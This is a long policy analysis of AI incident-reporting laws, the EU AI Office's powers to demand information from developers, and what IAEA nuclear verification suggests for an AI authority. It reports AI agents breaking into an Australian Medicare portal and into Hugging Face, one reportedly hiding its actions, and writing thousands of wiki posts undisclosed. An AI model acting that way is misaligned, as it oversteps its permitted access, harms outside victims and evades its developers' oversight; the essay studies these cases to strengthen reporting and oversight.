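California's wording leaves room for delay because a company could argue that it has not discovered a critical safety incident until its lawyers decide that the event is one. OpenAI's framework describes a similar process, in which staff triage a potential incident, investigate it and then analyse whether it meets the legal criteria for a report. Under New York's second trigger, a developer has 72 hours to report once it has facts that would lead a reasonable person to believe that an incident happened, even if it has not finished its analysis.

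All of these clocks depend on what the developer knows. A company that doesn't examine its own logs may never start one.

The rules also differ on what follows the first report. Under the EU Code, a developer with an unresolved incident must send an update at least every four weeks, then a final report within 60 days of resolving it that covers the root cause and the chain of events. New York allows but does not require a developer to amend its report when it learns more, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

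These laws don't cover most near misses. Kolt and colleagues want developers to report them, as airlines and hospitals do, because a safeguard that almost failed is a useful warning. They point out that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 2,000 reports, covers only tangible harm from AI systems already in use. Scientists have separately proposed an international incident registry.

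### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model for internal use, without the full safeguards of its public products. It gave the model a research question about government spending on skin medicines. An agent running on the model tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance, and found a way to make the server run commands without an account or password. It read internal files and wrote a file of its own. OpenAI says it has found no evidence that the agent reached anyone's medical records.

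The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), a report on the parliamentary hearing of 6 October, dates the access to 18 June and the notice to 10 September. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, documents that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November put the access between 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in San Francisco. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. The company's email to Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, arrived at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, Australian time.

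The delay from access to notice was therefore 83 days, not the 84 you get by counting from 18 June to 10 September, because that count combines a Californian date with an Australian one. For the first 54 days or so, OpenAI apparently did not know what its agent had done. It found out by searching its older records for further victims after other agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, in July. It then waited at least 29 days to tell Australia.

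Only those 29 days count under the three rules. If all three had been in force and had covered the incident, a reporting period that began on 12 August would have ended on 15 August in New York, on 17 August under the EU's deadline for cybersecurity breaches and on 27 August in California. OpenAI would have missed all three deadlines, the last by two weeks.

The incident probably didn't qualify under California's law, however, and New York's was not yet in force. Nobody was killed or injured, and nothing suggests damage near the billion-dollar threshold for a catastrophe. Both states also cover a model that deceives its own developer to escape control, but only if the behaviour shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The published accounts instead describe an intrusion into somebody else's server. The Hugging Face case may be a closer fit, since an agent there reportedly tried to hide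 its actions. The EU's category for cybersecurity breaches might cover the Medicare portal incident, although Kodama and Chen's example is theft of the developer's own model weights. Even then, the report would have gone to European authorities, and none of the three rules would have obliged OpenAI to tell Australia.

Australia also lost time after the email arrived. OpenAI had sent it to a general address for tips from the public, and Services Australia didn't notice it for almost 36 hours. Its staff confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the flaw on 19 September, nine days after the email. An authority with one desk for urgent reports and a current list of national contacts could have saved most of that time.

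The first notice was also incomplete. In the email, OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that the company's later public statement lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. A short deadline will produce more such errors, so developers should also have a duty to correct them.

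At the October hearing, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone. He said it had since learned "that it is better to inform even with partial information". Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. This is a strong argument for a legal duty to report, because only the developer knew about the breach.

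A duty to report would not have shortened the first 54 days. In the week before the hearing, OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day searching about 50 petabytes of records with some 7,000 GPUs. It has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. Few companies will search on that scale unless they have to. An authority could require developers to review the logs of agents with internet access within a fixed number of days after each run, so that they could not put off discovery indefinitely.

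### Why developers hold back, and what might change that

Kwon's explanation is plausible, but it does not account for every failure to disclose. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, described how agents had written roughly 18,000 posts on a dormant wiki, an incident OpenAI left undisclosed for weeks. OpenAI said it had treated this as a case of misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from a model's intended goals or constraints, whereas it had handled Hugging Face as a security incident. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that misalignment without a security breach or measurable harm fits no category in the EU Code. Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI also took months to report similar incidents, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment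 incidents*.

OpenAI responded on 16 September with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. The company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve, but complex cases have no fixed timetable, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. OpenAI says the Hugging Face incident would have counted as complex, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026), and the Medicare breach probably would have too, since it also involved an outside victim. The voluntary deadlines are therefore shortest for simple cases, which matter least to other governments.

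Legal exposure gives developers a reason to delay reporting. After the Hugging Face attack, 15 US states demanded that OpenAI preserve evidence, and California's attorney general is reportedly investigating. Australia, which learned of the Medicare breach from an OpenAI email, is considering whether the breach violated its laws. Competition is another reason to delay, because a full incident report can reveal to rivals what an unreleased model can do and how the company trains it.

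Reputation may be the hardest of these problems to fix. At the hearing where OpenAI apologised, Anthropic said it had found no cases involving Australian government websites. Outsiders can't tell whether its models behaved better or it searched less thoroughly. As long as that's true, the company that searches most thoroughly is likely to get the worst publicity.

The recipients of a report may also want the incident kept quiet. On 18 September, staff in the Australian minister's office asked whether OpenAI's new timetable meant it would soon publicise the Medicare breach. The security chief of Services Australia replied that he would seek an agreement that OpenAI would not publish anything without mutual consent.

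A safe harbour would limit the liability a developer risks by reporting. Regulators would waive or reduce penalties for a developer that reports promptly and fully, or courts would refuse to admit the report as evidence against it. In US aviation, for example, a pilot who reports an unintentional violation to a NASA-run programme within ten days can usually avoid the penalty. But a careless company could escape penalties just by filing a report. Lawmakers could limit this by excluding deliberate or repeated violations and by leaving victims free to sue. An international authority could not grant such protection on its own, since it has no control over courts in California or Australia. Its members would have to write the safe harbour into their own laws.

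Confidential reporting mainly addresses developers' concerns about rivals and reputation. New York's form will require only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use, according to IRMI, a publisher of insurance reference material. Members of the public will also be able to file one. But confidentiality removes some of the pressure to improve. Incident reports to California's emergency office are exempt from the public records law, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says the consequences of these reports are unclear. The office's first annual report to the state Legislature on the incidents it has reviewed is due on 1 January 2027. Kolt and colleagues' reciprocity rule would give companies an incentive to report, because a developer that reported nothing would learn nothing about its competitors' failures.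 Whichever channel is used, victims also have to be told directly, since a confidential report to California would not have fixed the flaw in the Medicare portal.

If a company still says nothing, an authority depends on the company's employees to report. SB 53 protects safety staff only if they report a violation of the law or a danger of catastrophe, which the Institute for Law & AI puts at fifty deaths or a billion dollars in damage. Outside evaluators get no protection from retaliation. A general California law protects other employees who report illegal conduct. To be protected, an OpenAI engineer who read the Medicare log in August would have needed reason to think that somebody had broken the law, because the harm was far too small to count as catastrophic. It is doubtful that either law would have covered a call to officials in Canberra. Staff whose contracts fall under EU law gained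 enforceable protection in August 2026 and can write to the AI Office through an online tool. An international authority could open a similar tool on its first day, but employees would use it at their own risk until member countries changed their employment laws.

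## How a right to information binds a company abroad

Employment law is one example of a wider legal difficulty. A treaty binds the states that join it, but the logs, test results and weights an authority wants to see belong to companies. OpenAI could not breach a treaty on AI reporting, because companies do not join treaties. The authority therefore needs a legal route from its member states to the developer. There are four main routes, which governments can combine.

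### Four routes and where they break

The traditional route is a treaty in which each home state promises to pass a law that makes its developers report. Most of the designs described earlier work this way, and the IAEA also makes its agreements with states. One weakness is that the home state may not join, or may join but be slow to pass the law. The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the implementing law until October 1998, and the Commerce Department did not issue its rules on company declarations until December 1999. American courts may be unable to enforce a treaty obligation before Congress legislates. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the US Supreme Court accepted that a judgment of the International Court of Justice bound the United States internationally, but refused to enforce it because Congress had not passed a law giving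 it effect. The legislature can also write exceptions into the law. And if a developer lies, the authority can complain only to the developer's government.

A supranational regulator can bind companies without a national law for each duty. The EU's member states have transferred powers to its institutions, so an EU regulation applies to companies directly, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, can fine a company without asking any national government. This works only where states have already transferred the power. The Commission cannot search an office in San Francisco, and the US and Chinese governments seem unlikely to let a global body give orders to their companies.

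The third route makes disclosure a condition of selling in a market. It can bind a developer in any country, without the home state's consent, if the developer wants to sell in that market. But it works poorly for models that the developer does not sell. The model behind the Medicare breach was for OpenAI's internal use, so a condition on sales in Australia might not have covered it.

Finally, a company can bind itself by contract or public promise. This is the quickest route, and it has produced the testing agreements with CAISI and the Seoul commitments, which CSIS says 20 companies signed. But a company can decline to sign, or leave when the agreement expires, and its home state can forbid it to perform the contract. Contracts are stronger when the other party controls something the company needs. The International Seabed Authority, which controls mining of the seabed beyond national waters,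 signs exploration contracts directly with companies, which must then report to it every year. An AI authority might get similar leverage from control over chips, as in Belfield's scheme, but it has nothing comparable to offer today.

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, combines the second and third routes. Its powers come from EU law and apply to American and Chinese developers because those developers sell in Europe.

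### What the AI Office can demand

The AI Act covers any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is established. General-purpose models can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The definition, which Kodama and Chen quote in full, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Lawyers are now arguing about that exception.

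Providers must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of models "with systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include those trained with more than 10^25 operations, must also evaluate the models, assess and reduce their risks, secure them and report serious incidents. According to European Commission guidance, a provider must also notify the Commission when it knows that it is developing such a model, so the AI Office may hear of a model before its release.

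A provider based outside the EU must first appoint, by written mandate, a representative established in the EU, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*. The AI Office can address its questions to the representative instead of the provider. If the representative has reason to think that the provider is breaking the rules, Article 54 requires the representative to resign and immediately tell the AI Office why. The representative gives the AI Office a contact within reach of European courts, but may know little about the model, since a provider can hire a specialist firm for the job. Some providers of open-source models do not need a representative.

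The main information right is in Article 91. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law of 8 July 2026 that amended many parts of the Act, did not change it. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 91*, consolidated on 27 July, the Commission may request the documentation the Act requires and any further information it needs to assess the provider's compliance. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider first. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the possible fines, and the provider or its representative "shall supply" the information. Lawyers may answer for a client, but the client remains responsible for errors and omissions.

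Every question must relate to compliance with the Act. A government that only wanted early warning of what a foreign laboratory will build next would have to tie its question to a duty under the Act.

The AI Office can evaluate the model itself under *Article 92* if the provider's answers are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, in particular after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. In either case, it must first consult the European AI Board, which represents the member states. It can then request access through an API (the interface that lets outside software use a model) or by other technical means, including source code. The European Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. Articles 91 and 92 do not provide for searches of a provider's offices or data centres.

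The AI Office can act on what it finds. *Article 93* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the provider offers commitments during another structured dialogue, the Commission can make them legally binding.

Article 78 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, protects the information that providers hand over. The Commission must guard trade secrets and source code, request only the data it strictly needs, and delete that data when it no longer needs it. It may exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU if their countries have a suitable confidentiality arrangement with it. An Australian regulator could in principle learn of OpenAI's answers this way. But the article refers to the authorities of other countries, not to international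 organisations, so a new international authority would probably need an amendment or an agreement of its own.

Fines enforce all of this. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 101*, a provider that intentionally or negligently ignores a request, gives a misleading or incomplete answer or refuses access to a model risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a provider with a turnover of €20 billion, the ceiling is

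0.03 × €20 billion = €600 million

which is 40 times the alternative figure. The percentage gives the higher ceiling for any company with a turnover above €500 million. A laboratory with no sales at all could still owe €15 million, which avoids the weakness of California's revenue threshold. Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and hear its reply, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the amount.

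The AI Office may not have enough staff to use these powers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Omnibus added a requirement that the AI Office receive "adequate resources", but made it subject to the ordinary budget procedure.

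### The first requests

Providers' duties began on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until a year later. During that year, the AI Office held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with providers. The Commission describes these as its "first tool of choice" and intended to continue them and to use formal powers where dialogue was not enough.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, but Mätzler's date is probably more reliable because his firm represents providers. One set of questions covered security, evaluations by outside experts and the monitoring of models after release. The other, about copyright and training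 data, went to more than 30 companies.

The requests were titled "Simple request for information", which could suggest that answering is optional, but Article 91 requires model providers to answer. Mondaq explains that the rule is different for certain AI systems that the AI Office supervises under another article. For those systems, a company may ignore a simple request and risks a fine only if it gives a misleading answer.

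The Commission did not name the recipients at first. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, told Euractiv only that they included leading developers, according to *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. In October she named OpenAI and Anthropic and said that several Chinese firms also had to provide information, according to dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) cites a Euronews report that the AI Office had found the two American companies' voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient.

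Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that by 9 November OpenAI and Anthropic had answered the first safety questions and the AI Office was analysing their replies. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the AI Office sent both companies more questions on 6 November, asking how many incidents their agents had caused, which models were involved and what had happened in Europe. Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents, as the law requires, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture. She said it had learned of some incidents from the press, and that the companies themselves did not always know what their agents were doing.

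Those replies arrived on 24 November, according to the technology site KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources as saying that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the answers. The Commission had not fined either company.

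In under four months, the AI Office got written answers from two American developers without help from the US government. No government had a comparable legal power over them before. But it is much harder to tell whether the answers are complete, especially when a company has not searched its own logs.

Whether the Act covers these incidents is also disputed. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of models that escape from a test environment, and Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that lawyers contest the Act's reach. The companies could cite the exception for research before a model goes on the market. But Article 55 requires providers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce risks from development as well as use. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents might count as a failure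 of risk assessment during internal research.

The Commission's case is probably stronger if the model was already on sale in Europe when the incident happened. For an experimental model that no customer ever used, the companies have a serious argument. An international authority could avoid that argument if its founding treaty applied the reporting duty to companies that train or run a model, whether or not they sell it.

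### The missing training-data summaries

Compliance was worse where the AI Office had a clear rule but no power to enforce it. Since August 2025, a provider that releases a new general-purpose model in the EU has had to publish a summary of its training data using the AI Office's template. The summary is meant to include a list of the top 10% of internet domains by the volume of content taken from them.

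Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), an opinion piece by Zuzanna Warso and Paul Keller, looked at what OpenAI, Google and the French company Mistral published with models they released between August and December 2025. Each company gave a few general sentences about the data, for example that it included publicly available information from the internet. All three had expressly accepted the duty by signing the Code of Practice.

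*How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) still found no summaries from OpenAI, Google or xAI in March. It found and graded five from other developers. Four passed, including those from Hugging Face and the Swiss AI project, while the one for Microsoft's Phi model failed. The sample is small, but it shows that a small team can write an adequate summary, so cost is a weak excuse for a large company.

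Neither article includes a reply from the companies, so their reasons have to be inferred. Blankvoort and colleagues presume that they exploited the year without enforcement. Warso and Keller suggest that each was waiting for a rival to publish first, or that none wanted to admit that all of them train on nearly the same material. They argue that a summary would reveal no real trade secrets. That is plausible for a list of popular websites, though a developer facing copyright suits might still prefer not to publish one. Warso and Keller also think the template is too vague, and doubt that even a complete summary would tell individual copyright holders whether a company had used their work.

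The Commission responded in August 2026 with the second set of requests. According to Mondaq, these went to companies that had neither published a detailed summary nor taken part in the informal dialogues. A company that joined the dialogues may therefore not have received a request in this round, even if it had published nothing. When Virkkunen described the replies in November, she covered the safety questions but did not say what the 30 or so companies had answered about their data.

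The Commission can also encourage cooperation in gentler ways. A developer that refuses to sign the Code, as Meta did, must show by other means that it complies. It may also receive more requests for information and model access, according to Commission guidelines quoted by Kodama and Chen. The Commission must also take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. But getting developers to sign the Code was evidently not enough to get the summaries produced.

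### When the home state forbids disclosure

EU law can require what the law of a developer's home state forbids. The AI Office might ask to test an American model under Article 92 while a US export control bars foreigners from using it, as one did with Mythos and Fable in June 2026. The developer would break US law by giving officials in Brussels access, and would risk a fine of up to 3% of its turnover by refusing. A similar conflict could arise over test results that the US government has classified.

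Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act contain no exception for a provider whose home state forbids it to answer. The provider could argue that its failure to answer was neither intentional nor negligent because it was obeying its own government, or at least that the Commission should reduce the fine on grounds of proportionality. No court has yet ruled on this question under the Act.

Courts have faced the same problem in other fields, often because of blocking statutes, which forbid companies to give information to foreign authorities. A French statute makes it a crime to hand over certain business information for use in foreign proceedings. In *Aérospatiale* (1987), the US Supreme Court held that American courts could still order French companies to produce evidence, but should weigh the interests of both countries. European judges may well treat an American prohibition the same way.

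Chinese developers have a similar problem. China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organisations to give data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. It's debatable whether the AI Office counts as such a body, but a cautious company would ask the Chinese government before answering the Office's requests, and the government would then decide what information the Office could receive.

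Some conflicts have practical solutions. The developer can ask its government for a licence, or the AI Office can narrow its question. The Commission may also appoint independent experts, so an American expert might be able to run tests that a Belgian official could not, if the US government allowed the results to leave the country. All of these solutions still depend on some cooperation from the home state.

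An agreement between governments is more reliable. US law used to prevent American internet companies from giving the contents of users' messages directly to foreign police. The CLOUD Act of 2018 lets the United States lift that ban for countries that sign an agreement with it, and the agreement with Britain took effect in 2022. A treaty on AI could likewise require each member to lift its prohibitions on sending specified reports to the authority. Without such a clause, higher fines would raise the penalty for withholding a report but leave the developer still unable to obey both the authority and the law that forbids the disclosure.

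Legal power to request information does not guarantee answers, as a case outside AI suggests. According to a briefing by the law firm Sorainen (2026), the Commission's preliminary view is that the Chinese online retailer Temu failed to comply with several requests for information and documents in a foreign subsidies investigation. In that case the Commission could also make an unannounced inspection in Ireland, which Articles 91 and 92 do not allow it to do with AI developers.

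### Leaving the market

A developer that finds the demands intolerable can stop selling in the EU or never start. In 2024 Meta withheld its multimodal Llama models, which process images as well as text, from the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks in 2023 after an order from the country's privacy regulator, then made changes and restored access.

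A developer that leaves the EU market is still liable for breaches committed while its model was on sale there, but the Commission may have trouble collecting fines. Courts in the EU enforce them, but American courts have traditionally refused to enforce foreign penalties. A developer with no assets or customers left in Europe could perhaps avoid paying.

For a large developer, though, leaving would usually cost more than a fine. If the provider with a €20 billion turnover earns a quarter of it in the EU, the maximum fine of €600 million equals about six weeks of its EU revenue. The fine would equal a full year of that revenue only if the EU supplied 3% of its turnover. The comparison is rough because the company would lose its profit on EU sales rather than the full revenue, and because the Commission could fine it again. A developer might also leave to protect a secret that is worth more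 to it than the EU market.

Smaller countries have much less leverage. If a country that supplies 1% of a developer's turnover copied the EU's fine, the maximum would equal three years of the developer's sales there, and the developer might leave. Countries could avoid this by jointly requiring disclosure to a common authority and closing all their markets to any developer that refused.

Even a large combined market would not bring every model under the right to information. When a developer withdraws a model from the EU market, or the Commission orders a recall, the model can keep running in a data centre in California. Its agents could still break into a server in Lyon, and the AI Office might have lost its clearest legal ground for requesting information about them.

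## What nuclear inspection shows about checking declarations

The AI Office can fine a developer for a misleading answer only if it discovers that the answer is misleading. The IAEA has faced the same problem with nuclear declarations for decades. In 2025 it carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications in 191 states, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). Much of what its inspectors may ask for today stems from past cases in which states withheld information.

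### From declaration to conclusion

A state that joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. Iran's agreement, which took effect in 1974, requires it to send accounting reports on its nuclear material and design information on its facilities, and to give inspectors the access they need to verify both (IAEA, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, 2026).

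Accounting starts with a physical count. The operator of a plant lists all its nuclear material by type, quantity, form and location, and notes any changes since the last report. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, explains that this list feeds into a larger calculation, the material balance:

MUF = PB + X − Y − PE

PB is the stock at the beginning of the period, X is what came in, Y is what went out, and PE is the stock that the operator finds at the end. MUF stands for "material unaccounted for". Suppose a plant starts with 800 kg of uranium, receives 1,200 kg and ships 1,150 kg. It should have 850 kg left. If the count finds 848.5 kg,

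MUF = 800 + 1,200 − 1,150 − 848.5 = 1.5 kg

Scales are never exact and some uranium sticks to the pipes, so a small gap between the recorded and measured amounts is normal. Analysts work out how much of the gap these causes could explain and question the rest.

Inspectors also check the figures that go into the formula. They compare the operator's records with the state's reports, count containers, weigh some of them, measure their radiation and send samples to a laboratory. They put seals on containers that should stay shut and review footage from surveillance cameras. If a seal is intact at the next visit, the earlier measurement still holds. The IAEA calls this "continuity of knowledge".

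The IAEA uses a fixed "significant quantity" to decide how much missing material matters. For highly enriched uranium, this is 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235, roughly the amount at which a bomb becomes possible. The agency aims to detect the loss of that much within about a month. It also draws a conclusion about each country roughly once a year, based on the state's reports, inspectors' findings and information from elsewhere. Krawec thinks the system works because each of these sources can expose errors in the others.

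### Correct but incomplete

A declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it leaves nothing out. The IAEA verifies correctness and completeness separately, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses that distinction as the starting point for its own framework. Accounting is a good test of correctness but almost useless for completeness, because uranium that was never recorded causes no discrepancy in the accounts.

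Iraq took advantage of this in the 1980s. Under its safeguards agreement, inspectors regularly checked its declared reactor fuel at the Tuwaitha research centre and found it in order. Meanwhile, Iraq was developing ways to enrich uranium for weapons, some of them in other buildings at the same centre. The inspectors had no routine right to enter those buildings because Iraq had not declared any nuclear material there.

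The programme came to light only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. A UN Security Council resolution gave inspectors the right to go anywhere, and other governments gave them intelligence about where to look. Iraq still left the enrichment programme out of its first declarations. In late June, Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots as inspectors tried to enter a site and photographed lorries taking enrichment equipment away. Iraq admitted to the programme in July. It's hard to imagine a state that hadn't lost a war, or any company, accepting such intrusive terms.

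In 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single experiment. Samples that inspectors took at the site contradicted this. One plutonium isotope slowly decays into americium, which chemical separation removes, so the amount of americium in a sample indicates when the plutonium was last purified. The samples indicated several separations over about three years. North Korea had apparently made more plutonium than it declared, but inspectors could not tell from the samples how much more.

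In February 1993 the IAEA asked for a special inspection of two sites that seemed to contain waste from the undeclared work, as its agreement with North Korea allowed when routine inspections were not enough. North Korea refused, saying that these were military sites with no connection to its nuclear programme, and in March announced that it would leave the treaty. It suspended that decision in June, left for good in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The right to a special inspection did not get inspectors into the two sites, but it forced North Korea to refuse openly, and other governments learned much more from that refusal than they would have from a routine report.

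No IAEA inspector has worked in North Korea since 2009, so the agency relies heavily on satellite images. In November 2026 its director general, Rafael Grossi, described a new extension to the Yongbyon enrichment plant whose exterior was finished in late October, according to An ninh Thủ đô's *Tổng giám đốc IAEA nói gì về hoạt động làm giàu urani*. Such images can show that the building exists, but not what the machines inside are producing.

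### The Additional Protocol

The IAEA's members responded to Iraq and North Korea by expanding the agency's right to information. In May 1997 its Board of Governors approved the Model Additional Protocol, a supplement that each state may sign. More than 140 states now have one in force.

| | Comprehensive safeguards agreement | Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| What the state declares | Nuclear material and the facilities that handle it | Also uranium mines, relevant research that uses no nuclear material, the manufacture of centrifuge parts, and every building on a nuclear site |
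| Where inspectors go | Mainly agreed points in declared facilities | Any place on a nuclear site and other declared locations; elsewhere, to take environmental samples |
| Usual notice | 24 hours to a week | 24 hours, or two hours if inspectors are already at the site |

The Protocol requires states to report on items other than nuclear material that a secret programme would need. A factory that makes centrifuge parts, for example, has no uranium for inspectors to weigh, but if it makes far more parts than the declared enrichment plants need, there may be an undeclared plant. An AI authority could ask similar questions about chip purchases, electricity contracts or data centres under construction, and compare the answers with the training runs a developer had declared.

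Environmental sampling was the other big change. Enrichment leaves microscopic particles of uranium that are very difficult to clean up, so a cotton swab from a wall can reveal enrichment that ended years ago. A deleted training run doesn't necessarily leave a similar trace. Computer logs may record it, but the inspected company usually controls them.

### Iran

The IAEA had outside help in discovering Iran's secret enrichment programme. An exiled opposition group made the enrichment site at Natanz public in 2002. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) says that Iranian whistleblowers revealed the programme and the IAEA then inspected. That is closer to what happened than the account in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a proposal for controlling AI chips, which credits the agency's monitoring with uncovering the programme. In Iraq, too, outside intelligence helped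 inspectors find what they were looking for. North Korea is the clearest case in which the agency's own measurements exposed a false declaration.

Iran later applied the Additional Protocol for two periods without ratifying it. During the second, inspectors took samples at places Iran had not declared. UN News (2025) reports that samples from three of these sites, Varamin, Marivan and Turquzabad, contained man-made uranium particles, and that Iran never gave a technically credible explanation. The IAEA concluded that the three sites had been part of an organised nuclear programme that ran until the early 2000s.

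The United States left the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018 and restored sanctions. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Protocol, so inspectors could no longer visit the workshops that make and assemble centrifuges. The IAEA has not been able to verify Iran's centrifuge inventory since.

Iran also stopped giving early notice of new facilities. Under an old rule, a state normally had to describe a new plant no later than 180 days before nuclear material arrived, when the plant might be almost complete. The current rule requires this information as soon as the state decides to build. The IAEA says Iran is the only state with a comprehensive agreement and significant nuclear activities that doesn't follow the current rule. Developers could similarly choose to report a training run when they decide on it or shortly before it begins.

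One consequence is that the IAEA does not know the precise location of an enrichment plant that Iran has declared near Isfahan, according to the agency's June 2026 report. Inspectors planned to examine the plant in June 2025 but cancelled when the war began. They have never been inside, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026).

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. Israel began bombing the next day and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month. On the eve of the strikes, by its estimate, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kg. At the full 60%, the stock would contain

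0.6 × 440.9 kg ≈ 265 kg

of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The unverified 8 kg would contain less than 5 kg of uranium-235, about a fifth of one. The agency therefore knew this declared stock to within a fraction of a bomb's worth, and then lost sight of all of it.

Inspectors regained some access for a while. Iran and the IAEA agreed on new procedures in Cairo in September 2025, and the IAEA (2025) reported that inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities by 19 November. The next day the Board asked for regular reports on the uranium stock, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement over. In February 2026, satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to the tunnels where Iran had stored some of its enriched uranium. The IAEA asked to go in, and Iran refused, citing the military threat. At the end of that month the United States and Israel attacked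 again.

Since then, inspectors have seen only the Bushehr power plant, in June and September. In November, the IAEA still could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. This leaves open whether Iran moved the uranium, lost it under rubble or left it where it was.

Iran says that it cannot admit inspectors while it is under threat of attack. On 29 November its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, argued that the IAEA cannot demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026). Iran also accuses the two countries of using the inspectors' authority as cover for the strikes, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*.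 Grossi has said repeatedly that nobody should ever attack nuclear facilities, but he maintains that Iran's agreement remains in force and that Iran cannot suspend it. The first bombs of the 2025 attack fell a day after the Board's finding. That timing does not show that the finding caused the attack, but a government that has to list its largest data centres with an international body might remember it.

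The agency's members were slow to act on what they knew. Under its Statute, the Board must report non-compliance to the UN Security Council. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026) states that the Board had put off reporting Iran at five meetings to give it more time. The Board reported Iran on 9 September 2026. Of its 35 members, 23 voted in favour, and China, Russia and Niger voted against, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

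Losing access for a year and a half would harm an AI authority more than the IAEA. Uranium lasts, so the figures from June 2025 are still a reasonable starting point for a search for it. A list of a developer's models from the same month would describe systems the company has probably since replaced.

### Which tools an AI authority could borrow

In a paper for the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), Krawec considers whether each of 24 verification tools that the IAEA uses could work for AI. She takes no position on whether the world needs an "IAEA for AI". She sorts the tools into three streams: information from states, information from the agency's own inspections and measurements, and everything else, such as news reports and satellite images. She then looks for an equivalent of each tool for both the development of models and the hardware they run on.

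She then assessed how technically complex the tool would be, whether it would need several countries to cooperate, who would be willing to use it, and whether that could happen within a year or would take much longer. Most of the tools she considers promising in the near term don't depend on measuring nuclear material, though many of the IAEA's tools do.

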